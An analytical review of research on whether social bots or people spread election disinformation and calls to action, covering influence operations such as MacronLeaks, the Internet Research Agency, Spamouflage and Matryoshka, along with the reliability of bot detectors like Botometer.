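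Bots and people also differed in their hashtags. The bots' most common hashtags included QAnon slogans and Trump campaign tags, while people used a mixture of Trump and Biden tags. About 13% of the accounts that endorsed a conspiracy theory were likely bots, compared with 5% of those that never shared one. The team suggests that this may partly be a by-product of programming bots to join in with whatever attracts engagement, since inflammatory subjects attract it.

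Bots were over-represented among the accounts that endorsed conspiracy theories, but about 87% of those accounts were not likely bots. If bots repeat some people much more than others, they can change the balance of a conversation without introducing new subjects. Removing the bots would then make some themes less prominent but would not eliminate them.

### Who spreads falsehood

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* makes the strongest case that bots matter to the spread of false news. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) tracked 389,569 articles from 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had identified as unreliable. They collected every public tweet that linked to them between May 2016 and March 2017, about 13.6 million tweets.

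In a random sample of accounts that had shared at least one of the articles, Botometer labelled 6% as bots, and these had posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to such articles. The sample contained only 915 accounts, so the 31% came from about 55 bots. A separate sample of the most active sharers supports the result, since a third of those accounts were labelled as bots.

Shao and colleagues also found that, among the accounts that shared the 1,000 most viral articles, likely bots were more common in the first few seconds after an article appeared than later. Bots tended to mention users with many followers, presumably to get retweeted. One account mentioned Trump in 19 tweets, each with a link to the same false claim that millions of illegal immigrants had voted.

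People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted bots almost as much as they retweeted other people. The more bots shared an article, the more people shared it, and people's sharing rose faster than the bots'. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that bots led people to share the articles. It could also mean that articles with wide appeal attract bots.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They found that stories fact-checkers had judged false spread farther and faster than those judged true, above all in politics. Bots sped up the spread of both kinds equally. To check whether bots explained the gap, the researchers removed every account that a detector rated as more than 50% likely to be a bot, according to Digital Trends, a technology news site. The gap remained, Vosoughi told MIT News.

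The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Shao and colleagues asked how much bots contribute to the spread of unreliable articles. Vosoughi and colleagues asked why false news spreads better than true news. Suppose that people alone would share a false story 6,000 times and a true one 1,000 times, and that bots add half as much again to each:

| | Shares by people | Shares added by bots | Total |
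|---|---|---|---|
| False story | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| True story | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

Bots account for a third of the false story's shares. But with or without bots, the false story gets six times as many shares as the true one, so the gap is due entirely to people's preferences.

Vosoughi and colleagues deleted bots' tweets from their dataset, but that leaves in place any retweets by people who saw a story only because a bot had pushed it. If bots prompt more of this sharing for false stories than for true ones, the method would miss part of their influence. Shao and colleagues found that people's sharing rose disproportionately with bots' sharing for unreliable articles but not for fact-checking articles. However, fact-checks are a particular kind of article with a particular audience, and may be a poor stand-in for true news in general.

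*Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* (2022) describes general agreement that bots influence conversations, but to an extent that varies by case, with some studies finding many bots and little effect. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* (Bovet and Makse, 2019) applied a causal model to 30 million tweets with links to news outlets, without separating bots from people. For traditional centre and left-leaning news, the top spreaders influenced the activity of Clinton's supporters. For fake news, Trump's supporters influenced the top spreaders instead. That fits the idea that demand from ordinary partisans drives the spread of false news, whether bots or people pass it on.

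### MacronLeaks

The best case that bots can start a campaign comes from France. On 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of the presidential election, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted emails and documents from Emmanuel Macron's team. People on the board said the documents proved tax fraud. Official investigations found that the documents were real but did not support the allegations.

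Ferrara (2017), in *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations*, collected nearly 17 million tweets about the election and identified about 350,000 from this campaign, which became known as MacronLeaks. Because Botometer cannot score suspended accounts, Ferrara trained a simpler detector on ten account features, including tweet count, follower count and whether the account still had the default profile. The detector, which was 92% accurate in tests, labelled 18,324 of the campaign's 99,378 accounts as bots.

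Spikes in the bots' tweets often came slightly before spikes in people's, so Ferrara suggested that bots can trigger cascades of disinformation. Ferrara based this on a minute-by-minute chart, not a statistical test of the delay. The accounts' histories are better evidence of a planned operation. Some of the bots were created in early November 2016, posted in support of the American far right for about a week around the US election, and then stopped until the following May. Ordinary supporters rarely behave like this, and Ferrara suspects a black market in reusable political bots.

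Even so, people started the campaign. After the anonymous post on 4chan, Jack Posobiec, an American far-right activist, shared a link to it on Twitter. WikiLeaks then shared the documents from its official account, which made the campaign go viral. Bots averaged 2.9 tweets each on the subject and people averaged 3.8, so bots posted only about one in seven of the tweets. Bots may well have sped up each wave of attention on Twitter, but they didn't produce the material or bring it to the site.

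The campaign also largely failed to reach French voters. Its tweets were mostly in English, and the most common words in participants' profiles were "MAGA" and "Trump". The bots amplified a message among people who already liked messages of that kind.

### The supersharers

In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) matched Twitter accounts to American voter records wherever a full name was unique within a city or state. This gave them a panel of 664,391 registered voters who were active around the 2020 election. Studies that start with unknown accounts have to guess which ones belong to people.

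From August to November 2020, 2,107 members of the panel (0.3%) posted 80% of its tweets linking to fake news sources. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues call them supersharers. They were 58 years old on average, and women and Republicans were over-represented among them. About 5% of the panel followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied almost a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower.

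Earlier research had suggested that such people used software to post on their behalf. To test this, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues took 100 accounts with Botometer scores of at least 0.7 from each of three groups and judged by hand, without knowing the group, whether the tweets looked automated. Because they examined only high-scoring accounts, they treat the result as an upper limit for the whole group. They also checked which apps people used to post:

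| | Supersharers | Heaviest sharers of other political news | Random panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots, at most | 7.1% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Used an app that can post automatically | 3.5% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Retweets as a share of tweets | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.7% |

Supersharers' posting times also looked much like everyone else's, but this is fairly weak evidence that they weren't bots, because Ferrara found that bots' timing had become indistinguishable from people's by 2018. The apps and the hand-checked accounts are stronger evidence. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues cannot rule out more sophisticated automation, but conclude that supersharers probably produced most of their posts by persistently retweeting by hand.

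Heavy retweeting is therefore not a reliable sign of automation, since retweets made up almost as large a share of supersharers' posts as of posts by the bot-labelled accounts in the 2018 midterm data. Some of the hyperactive "bots" that promoted QAnon may have been people like the supersharers. Suspension is a poor sign of automation too. Twitter had suspended 23% of the supersharers by December 2021, according to Baribi-Bartov and colleagues' supplement. Ferrara, however, had counted 13 of the 15 most active MacronLeaks bots as correctly labelled because they had been deleted, suspended or restricted.

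The supersharers also complicate the claim that bots spread disinformation while people call for action. The panel shared more fake news after election day, and most of the increase promoted allegations of election fraud. Ng and Carley collected the tweets they studied in the first week after election day. Real voters were spreading, on a large scale, the kind of story that Ng and Carley associate with bots.

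Some of these stories may have been true, because the study classified websites rather than individual articles. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues checked 50 tweets linking to fake news sources and could trace the main claim in 17 of them to a falsehood that fact-checkers had already identified. They could do the same for one of 50 tweets linking to other sources.

The panel cannot show what share of all fake news on Twitter came from bots. Matching accounts to voter records excludes most accounts with invented owners, and the panel covers only about 3% of American adults on Twitter. It does show that a few thousand people can flood a conversation with little or no help from software. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues do not know why the supersharers did it. They may have seen their retweets as political activism, misled others without meaning to, or set out to misinform.

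## The view that aims belong to operators, not to kinds of account

The supersharers' motives are unclear even though they probably posted by hand. A third view holds that any account's motives are hard to infer, because knowing whether software or a person posts reveals little about the purpose. Only operators have political aims, and an operator who runs bots may also pay people to post, or count on sincere supporters to repeat a message without knowing where it came from. On this view, the useful comparison is between operators, such as a foreign agency, a campaign's contractor or a voter acting alone. Sorting accounts into bots and people separates accounts that serve the same operator and groups them with unrelated ones.

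Kathleen Carley, who co-wrote the 2024 study behind the first view, has also produced evidence for this one. In *Distinguishing Disruptive Trolls from Automated Bots*, Uyheng and Carley treat automation and disruption as separate dimensions, using "troll" for anyone who disrupts a conversation. They found that messages labelled by hand as trolling were no more likely than others to come from bots, and that abusive accounts that looked human were more likely to be trolls. These findings suggest that a bot score is a poor guide to how an account treats other users, but they concern conduct rather than political aims.

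### The Internet Research Agency

The best-documented operator is the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans online. The US Senate Intelligence Committee describes the agency as Kremlin-backed and says it led an effort to sow discord and influence the 2016 election (*Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media*, 2019).

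Congress published a list of 2,752 Twitter accounts tied to the agency. *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* (Badawy, Addawood and colleagues, 2018) found 1,148 of them in Twitter data from 2016, of which 1,032 had written a total of 538,166 original tweets. The conservative accounts wrote about refugees, terrorism and Islam, while the liberal ones wrote about school shootings and the police. Grouping these accounts by subject would suggest two opposed camps, although they all had the same operator.

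Badawy and colleagues also studied the users who retweeted the agency's accounts. Among these users, conservatives produced about eight times as many tweets as liberals. Botometer labelled about 11% of the conservatives and 5% of the liberals as bots, so most of the accounts that spread the agency's material probably belonged to people.

The agency spread falsehoods and also urged people to act. It encouraged African-American voters to boycott the election or follow incorrect voting procedures, according to a report by the University of Oxford and the research company Graphika, summarised in CyberScoop's *Russian disinformation ops were bigger than we thought*. A post that gives voters the wrong procedure is both false and a call to action, so it belongs on both sides of Ng and Carley's contrast.

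The agency also organised real rallies in the United States, according to special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference. Staff announced a rally from an account with an invented American identity and messaged its followers to ask them to attend. They then looked among those who replied for an American willing to coordinate the event. Mueller found that the agency also ran a network of automated Twitter accounts to amplify existing content. A single operator therefore used disguised employees, bots and unwitting Americans in the same campaign.

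The agency had less success on Reddit. In April 2018 Reddit named 944 accounts that it suspected the agency of running, and left their posts visible so that outsiders could examine them. DFRLab, a group that investigates online influence campaigns, found in *#TrollTracker* (2018) that the accounts behaved much like the agency's accounts on Twitter and Facebook, posing in particular as supporters of the far right and of Black Lives Matter. Gizmodo reported that 662 of them had no karma, the score Reddit gives each account based on votes on its posts, and that eight had a negative score. Only 13 had more than 10,000 points, according to Engadget's *Reddit names 944 banned Russian propaganda-linked accounts* (2018). The most successful had almost 100,000 and often posted in a community of Trump supporters.

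Platforms can also misidentify an account's operator. Reddit later took four accounts off its list and lifted their bans, according to Global Voices' *In the Fight Against Pro-Kremlin Bots, Tech Companies Are Suspending Regular Users* (2018). Three belonged to one user, who probably aroused suspicion by running several accounts through a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. The fourth belonged to an American living in the country of Georgia.

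A perfect bot detector would classify the agency's hand-run accounts as human. Their appeals to boycott the vote would then count as evidence that people call for action, and their false claims would count as evidence that people spread disinformation.

### Paid teenagers in Arizona

Such operators can also be domestic. In September 2020 the *Washington Post* reported that Turning Point Action, a conservative youth organisation, was paying teenagers in Arizona to post messages supporting Trump. Many of the posts were identical or nearly so. Some included claims that mail-in ballots would lead to fraud, and others cast doubt on official coronavirus figures. The teenagers used their own accounts and did not disclose who was paying them. Twitter and Facebook suspended some accounts after the newspaper asked about them.

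Turning Point Action described the work as sincere activism by real people, and many of the teenagers may well have believed what they posted. But an organisation that readers could not see set the wording and the schedule. A study of the 2020 election that classified these accounts correctly would label them human and count their posts about mail-in fraud as ordinary people's opinions. A detector that relied on repetitive posting might label them bots instead. Neither label would show that someone had organised the posts.

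### How researchers detect coordination

A bot detector scores each account separately. Researchers looking for coordination instead compare accounts to see whether they are more alike than independent users would be, usually by checking for shared links, matching text and synchronised timing.

Take links first. Suppose that 10,000 different links are circulating and that two accounts each share 40 of them. If both chose at random, the expected number of links in common would be:

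40 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.16

Twenty links in common would therefore need an explanation. The explanation could be innocent, because two supporters of the same candidate will read many of the same news stories. Researchers can allow for this by giving more weight to rare links, or by counting only links that both accounts posted within a short time of each other.

For text, a program can break each post into short runs of words and compare the two sets:

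J = number of runs found in both posts / number of different runs found in either

Identical posts score 1 and posts with no runs in common score 0. If two posts contain 12 different runs between them and share nine, J is 0.75. This measure can detect posts that someone has copied and lightly edited, which a search for exact duplicates would miss. Timing helps separate copying from coincidence. Two accounts that post within seconds of each other once may be reacting to the same news, but they are unlikely to do it 50 times by chance.

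The researcher then links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and looks for dense clusters in the resulting network. This threshold involves the same trade-off as the one for bot scores. A low threshold links people who merely agree with each other, while a high one misses operators who vary their wording.

If both methods worked perfectly, they would still disagree about many accounts:

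| Accounts | Bot detector | Coordination detector |
|---|---|---|
| A single bot that posts polling averages | Flags it | Does not flag it |
| Bots that all repeat one operator's text | Flags them | Flags them |
| Paid people posting from a shared script | Does not flag them | Flags them |
| Paid people who each write their own posts | Does not flag them | May miss them |
| Volunteers who copy a message that a campaign has openly published | Does not flag them | Flags them, although nobody is hiding anything |

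The last row shows why a cluster of similar accounts is only a lead. To call it a coordinated network in the sense used here, an investigator also needs evidence that someone is secretly directing all the accounts. Platforms can look at internet addresses, login patterns and devices, which outsiders cannot see. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) says that such signals might convince Twitter that a network was operating from China, but did not always establish who was running it, whether the government had directed it or what it was trying to accomplish. DiResta studied dozens of these networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that used to receive data from platforms on the accounts they removed.

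Automation is also becoming a weaker clue to who is behind an account. Two Six Technologies, a company that tracks influence campaigns, studied covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. In *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, it reports that both groups now post more slowly, and that more of the pro-Russian accounts go quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. They posted about half as much in 2026 as in 2024, even though AI had made posts easier to produce.

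### A cross-platform network in 2024

Graphika has tracked Spamouflage, a China-linked operation, since 2019. The operation used fake accounts on more than 40 online platforms to post and then amplify videos and cartoons, according to *The Americans*, a report Graphika published two months before the 2024 US presidential election.

Only a small part of the operation posed as American. Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024) reported that Graphika had identified 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok that posed as Americans or US-focused activists, along with a fake news outlet on several platforms. At least five of the accounts posed as American voters. The operation rarely mentioned US elections directly in 2020, began to do so before the 2022 midterms, and did so more from mid-2023, criticising candidates and casting doubt on the electoral process.

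Investigators found these accounts by following an operation they already knew about, so the numbers are no basis for estimating how common such accounts are. They do show that researchers who study a single platform might miss most of an operation. A researcher with a sample of election posts from X could have found at most a handful of these accounts, and would have had no way to connect them to the same operator's material elsewhere.

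### Foreign operations in the 2026 midterms

Some of the clearest examples of posts that combine falsehoods with calls to action appeared before the US midterm elections of November 2026. On 11 and 12 September, at least eight posts on X included 16 fake videos in which well-known actors appeared to call Democrats criminals and paedophiles. Each video had the CNN logo and ended with a call to share it and not to support Democratic candidates, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026).

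Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed the posts to a Russian operation it calls Matryoshka, which uses bots, trolls and anonymous websites. The Insider saw the original posts but did not link to them, to avoid spreading the videos further.

Bloomberg found that bots also inflated the view counts of fabricated posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. Some of the celebrity clips urged people to join a campaign called #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The operators were using bots to promote a call to action. A study like Ng and Carley's would miss accounts that only add views, because they leave no posts to collect.

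A second Russian operation, which researchers call Storm-1516, used several kinds of account in turn. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how it spread a baseless accusation against a Democratic candidate for the Senate:

1. An account created the month before, with few followers, posted two fake videos.
2. A group of 15 accounts shared the post immediately. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies foreign propaganda, identified them as bots.
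3. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts. Researchers said all three had spread the operation's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships.
4. Other accounts then reshared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists.

One of the videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. That figure counts views rather than people and may include automated views. NPR's report also does not establish that the operation paid the three large accounts for these posts. But a study that separated bots from people would put the 15 sharers in one group and the influencers in the other, even though both promoted the same accusation.

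Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren have measured this operation's effect without sorting accounts. They followed 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, most of which claimed that he had bought a luxury such as a yacht. Few people had mentioned Zelenskyy and yachts together before, so they could track the yacht story's spread by counting posts on X that contained both words. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), Linvill says that a story made up 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on average in the week after it appeared. The count includes posts by bots, influencers, sincere believers and presumably people debunking the story. It measures how much an operator changed the subject of conversation, but it works only for stories with a distinctive vocabulary.

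According to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), Graphika reported on 30 October that China-linked Spamouflage accounts were also active, again posing as American voters on X and questioning the integrity of the election. Four accounts with a history in the operation were amplifying invented Trump supporters. Another, with more than 200,000 followers, presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but posted divisive material about the United States. Graphika could not determine whether someone had hijacked that account or its owner had sold it. Like the reused bots in MacronLeaks, it shows that an account can take on a new purpose without changing its name. China's embassy denied any interference.

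X announced two large actions against foreign networks before the vote. On 27 August it said it had found about 200,000 inauthentic accounts that it suspected were Chinese. Only about 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and data centres. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that X did not explain what the others were doing. X's statement therefore does not support counting all 200,000 as election bots.

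X linked its second action directly to the midterms. In October it suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three operations that it connected to Iran, Russia and China (*X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). X said the networks had targeted candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum".

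An operator's aims may explain why its accounts exist, but they don't show how many people the accounts reach. Even a large network may reach few people. DiResta recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms. Together they had posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, received no likes. Linvill thinks Spamouflage's 2026 effort has no chance of swaying a real political conversation.

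### Do operators give bots and people different jobs?

Supporters of the first view can accept that the aims belong to operators and still expect bots and people to do different work. An operator with both software and staff would use each for what it does best. The difference would then show up in the posts, and comparing bots with people would be a reasonable way to measure it.

There is good evidence that operators divide work among their accounts. In the Storm-1516 case, the bots shared the accusation at once and the large accounts carried it to a wider audience. Zhang notes that a China-linked operation Twitter disclosed in 2020 had 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 more to amplify them, or roughly six amplifiers for each core account. Two Six Technologies found a similar pattern on X. Each year about 15 of the pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers, and in 2026,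 72% of these accounts' posts contained original content, compared with 10% for all the covert accounts in the study.

However, these examples show some accounts supplying material and others spreading it, which is closer to the view that bots mainly amplify. None shows an operator giving disinformation to bots and calls to action to people. The Matryoshka videos count against such a split, since the same clips contained both disinformation and calls to action. Two Six Technologies' figures cannot show whether operators divided the work this way, because its definition of a covert account covers both bots and people who misrepresent themselves. The company also left out accounts that posted only about another country's politics, probably including many built for an American election.

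A gap between bots and people can also appear when no operator divides the work. Suppose that a foreign agency uses mostly bots and rarely calls for action, while a domestic campaign uses mostly people and often does. Every account posts equally often, and each operator gives its bots and its people the same messages:

| | Bots | People | Calls to action, as a share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign agency | 90 | 10 | 10% for both |
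| Domestic campaign | 10 | 90 | 40% for both |
| All accounts together | 100 | 100 | 13% for bots, 37% for people |

In the bottom row, people call for action almost three times as often as bots, but the gap comes entirely from which operator owns more bots. Ng and Carley's 2024 comparison pooled all the accounts on each platform, so it cannot distinguish this situation from one in which operators give bots and people different tasks.

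To tell the two apart, a researcher would need a full list of the accounts that one operator controlled, all their posts, including deleted ones, and a record of whether software or a person made each post. Platforms can often tell who made a post from the app and login records, whereas a detector's score would add errors to the comparison. People would then have to read a sample of posts and record false claims and calls to action separately, because one post can contain both.

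If, for several operators, the bots posted more falsehoods and fewer calls to action than the staff, the first view would still hold in a modified form. If there were no such difference within each operator, the pooled difference would reflect who owns the bots.

An operator's own instructions would be more direct evidence, and AI companies now see some of them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company banned ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users wrote prompts in Chinese asking for posts written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. The posts appeared on several platforms as part of a campaign against American data centres. Matching such prompts to the accounts that published the posts would show which messages an operator gave to software and which to people.

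## The view that bot labels are too unreliable for the comparison

Researchers rarely have records from the people who operate the accounts, so they rely on detectors to identify bots. Sceptics think detectors make too many mistakes for anyone to trust a comparison of what "bots" and "humans" post. Their objection applies both to the view that bots spread disinformation and to the view that they mostly amplify people, since the evidence for each comes largely from accounts labelled by Botometer or a similar tool. The people who build detectors accept many of the sceptics' measurements, but think the tools are still useful if researchers interpret the scores carefully.

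### Botometer on known people and known bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran Botometer on 4,134 Twitter accounts that they expected to be easy to classify. The people included 516 German members of parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots included 928 that were mostly self-declared, many of them from a public catalogue of creative bots, and 27 that posted in German. The remaining accounts came from a set that Botometer's builders had labelled by hand. The researchers used a script to request a score for every account each day for three months in 2019.

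A common measure of a bot detector is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Botometer's builders reported 0.94. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found 0.93 when they tested it on members of Congress and the English-language bots, but 0.77 on German politicians and the same bots, and 0.85 on all the accounts together.

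The AUC ignores how rare bots are. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, and applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier German study had used. The last row of this table follows from the first two:

| | All accounts | German politicians and bots |
|---|---|---|
| Real bots that Botometer labelled as bots (sensitivity) | 20% | 10% |
| Bot-labelled accounts that really were bots | 59% | 24% |
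| People whom it wrongly labelled as bots | about 2.5% | about 5.6% |

Even with an error rate of only 2.5% among people, 41% of the accounts that Botometer labelled as bots belonged to people.

These figures also show how much of a real difference between bots and people would survive the labelling. Let p be the share of bot-labelled accounts that are bots, and q the share of human-labelled accounts that belong to people. If mislabelled accounts post like others of their true type, then:

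measured gap = real gap × (p + q − 1)

For all accounts, p is 0.59 and q is about 0.87, so 46% of the real gap remains. For the German politicians and bots, p is 0.24 and q is about 0.86, so 10% remains. The 40-point gap in the earlier voter-fraud example would shrink to about 19 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

Labelling errors that are unrelated to what accounts post make bots and people look more alike, so they can't explain a difference between the two groups. If Ng and Carley's detector made only such errors, the contrast they found would understate the real one. The sceptics therefore need some reason to think that the errors depend on what accounts post, not just evidence of a high error rate.

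The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27.2% of the English-language bots scored both above and below 0.76 at least once, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the US politicians. A team that scored its accounts on a single day might have got noticeably different labels a week later.

Botometer's builders objected that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found only one plausible case, a politician whose Facebook posts appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted during the period. That seems to answer the objection well. But national politicians and openly declared bots are both unusual, so Botometer's error rates could be higher or lower for ordinary voters and covert election bots.

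### Three detectors on the 2018 midterms

Schuchard and Crooks (2021), in *Insights into elections*, ran three bot detectors on the same election conversation, a set of 43.5 million tweets from 3.2 million accounts collected in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterms. They applied a strict threshold of 0.8 to the scores from Botometer and BotHunter. The third detector, DeBot, flags accounts that repeatedly act at nearly the same time as others.

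BotHunter labelled 130,553 accounts as bots (4.08%), Botometer labelled 121,780 (3.80%) and DeBot labelled 20,605 (0.64%). Together they labelled 254,492 different accounts, of which all three agreed on eight. The right-hand column below shows the overlap one would expect if each detector had picked the same number of accounts at random:

| Detectors | Accounts that they all labelled as bots | Expected by chance |
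|---|---|---|
| Botometer and BotHunter | 16,565 | 4,965 |
| BotHunter and DeBot | 1,477 | 840 |
| Botometer and DeBot | 388 | 784 |
| All three | 8 | 32 |

Botometer and BotHunter agreed about three times as often as expected by chance, so they seem to detect something in common. But both tools labelled only about 7% of the accounts that either one labelled as bots. Botometer and DeBot agreed less often than expected by chance.

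The small overlap makes the detectors seem to disagree somewhat more than they do. A threshold of 0.8 excludes many accounts that a detector scored as fairly likely to be bots. Schuchard and Crooks also took DeBot's labels from an archive of bots it had already found, so an account that DeBot had never examined counted as human.

Schuchard and Crooks conclude that each detector finds a different kind of bot, and they recommend using several at once. That may be right, but combining detectors also combines their false positives. Nobody knew which of the 3.2 million accounts were bots, so the study can't show whether the three detectors found different bots or made different mistakes.

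The choice of detector changes what "bots" appear to do. Accounts that DeBot flagged as bots averaged 107 tweets each and those that BotHunter flagged averaged 21, while accounts that no detector flagged averaged 13. DeBot's bots were 0.75% of the accounts in the retweet network, but more than 20% of the 100 accounts with the most outgoing connections. No two detectors flagged the same bot among the 50 most central accounts on any of four centrality measures.

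*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar comparison, in which three detection methods gave very different results for 122,884 accounts in political discussions in five Western democracies.

### What detectors learn from their training sets

Hays and colleagues suggest that this disagreement arises because detectors learn how researchers collected their training accounts rather than what bots have in common. They examined 11 sets of labelled Twitter accounts widely used to train and test detectors. For each set, they built a decision tree that classified each account using at most four yes-or-no questions, and compared it with the best detector reported for that set.

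The simple trees did almost as well. On one popular dataset, where a neural network had scored nearly perfectly, a single question gave 98% accuracy. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from earlier research on natural disasters. On another dataset, TwiBot-20, asking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, within five percentage points of the best detector. Its creators had automatically labelled verified users as human.

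If these rules described bots in general, a detector trained on some sets would work on others. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on all the sets but one and tested it on the one they left out. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing) was between 0.52 and 0.62 for seven of the ten sets they left out. The other three, at 0.77 to 0.84, shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

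This test used at most four features, such as follower and tweet counts, so a detector like Botometer, which uses more than 1,000, might transfer better. Hays and colleagues doubt that a more powerful model would help much, because their simple rules already capture most of what these sets contain.

The finding matters for the 2020 election study because Ng and Carley trained their detector on several of the same sets. Hays and colleagues could sort the largest, 50,538 accounts from the 2018 midterms, with 97% accuracy using a single question about each account. Another set contains 62 political bots that one person ran to promote right-wing views in the United States. A detector trained on these bots may learn that person's habits rather than those of political bots in general.

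Hand labelling can also introduce political bias. Hays and colleagues cite recent evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions. A detector trained on such labels could learn to associate certain opinions with automation. This kind of error, unlike random mistakes, could make bots and people seem to post about different things when they don't.

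### The accuracy of Ng and Carley's detector

Ng and Carley tested their detector on nine collections of accounts. The middle column below also shows how often someone would be right by labelling every account a bot:

| Collection | Bots | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that Botometer users had reported as mislabelled | 27% | 83.08% |
| Self-declared Twitter bots | 100% | 91.60% |
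| Accounts that retweeted Italian tweets | 52% | 71.65% |
| Accounts that tweeted about stocks | 71% | 74.61% |
| 2018 US midterms | 84% | 85.23% |
| Political bots run by one person | 100% | 74.54% |
| Verified Twitter users | not listed | 99.57% |
| Reddit | 75% | 35.68% |
| Instagram fake followers | 100% | 60.26% |
| Average | | 75.14% |

The average weights each collection equally, so the 62 political bots count as much as the 50,538 midterm accounts. On the midterm accounts, the collection closest in subject to the 2020 study, the detector did only about one percentage point better than calling every account a bot. It did considerably better than that on the Italian retweeters and the accounts that Botometer users had reported.

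These figures also partly reflect memorization, because Ng and Carley trained their detector on about four-fifths of each collection and then tested it on the whole collection. They did this to make the comparison fair, since the two rival detectors, Botometer and BotHunter, had also trained on some of the same accounts.

The detector was 57.32% accurate on TwiBot-20, a dataset it had not been trained on. By Hays and colleagues' count, about 56% of the accounts in that dataset are bots, so labelling every account a bot would have been almost as accurate. The one-question rule about verified users was far more accurate, although it had the advantage of being trained on accounts from the same dataset.

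The Reddit result is the most damaging. The detector's accuracy is given as 35.68% in the main text and 34.68% in the appendix, on a collection it had partly trained on. Reversing every label would have given an accuracy of about 64%.

The collection contained about 500 bots and 167 people, and the detector labeled roughly 238 of these accounts correctly. Even if all 238 were bots, it found fewer than half of the bots. If it got all the people right, it found about 71 bots, or 14%. Ng and Carley do not report how many of the 238 were bots, so nobody can use these figures to correct the labels in the election data. The labels used to test the detector were also doubtful, because they came from Reddit users' complaints.

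In the same tests, BotHunter averaged 34.62% and Botometer 31.42%. Both work only on Twitter accounts with enough data, and Ng and Carley counted every account that a detector could not process as human. Both therefore scored zero on Instagram, where every account was a bot and neither detector could process any. Ng and Carley argue that this scoring reflects how detectors are used by researchers, who usually treat any account without a bot label as human. It is a fair measure of convenience but a poor measure of accuracy, so the averages don't show that BotHunter and Botometer were less than half as good at recognising bots.

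The small number of posts per account may also make the labels unreliable. Ng and Carley (2023), in *BotBuster*, found that an earlier version of their detector needed about 36 posts from an account to label it stably. In the 2020 election data, the average user wrote 3.7 posts on Twitter and 1.8 on Reddit. If the newer detector had only those posts, many of its labels may have been unstable.

### What a threshold of 0.5 assumes

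Ng and Carley's detector chooses the larger of two probabilities that add up to one, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, although they say it needs no threshold. The earlier BotBuster used an explicit threshold, labelling an account a bot when its probability of being one was at least 0.50.

Fixing the threshold does make results more consistent. Ng and Carley cite earlier work in which changing it moved the share of bots by as much as 15%. They note that when Elon Musk used Botometer to dispute Twitter's bot figures in 2022, a key question was which threshold he chose. Their detector also reports both probabilities, so an analyst can set aside accounts for which the two are close.

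But 0.5 is a sensible cut-off only if bots are about as common in the conversation as they were in the training data. In the training collections whose composition Ng and Carley list, roughly 80% of the accounts were bots. The odds that an account from such a population is a bot are 4 to 1 before considering any of its data. If the detector then gives the account a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, its data must have lowered the odds by a factor of four.

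If only 15% of the accounts in an election conversation are bots, the starting odds are 15 to 85, and the same evidence lowers them to about 0.044. An account that the detector gives a 0.5 probability of being a bot would then have only about a 4% chance of being one. An account would need a detector probability of about 0.96 to have an even chance of being a bot in this conversation.

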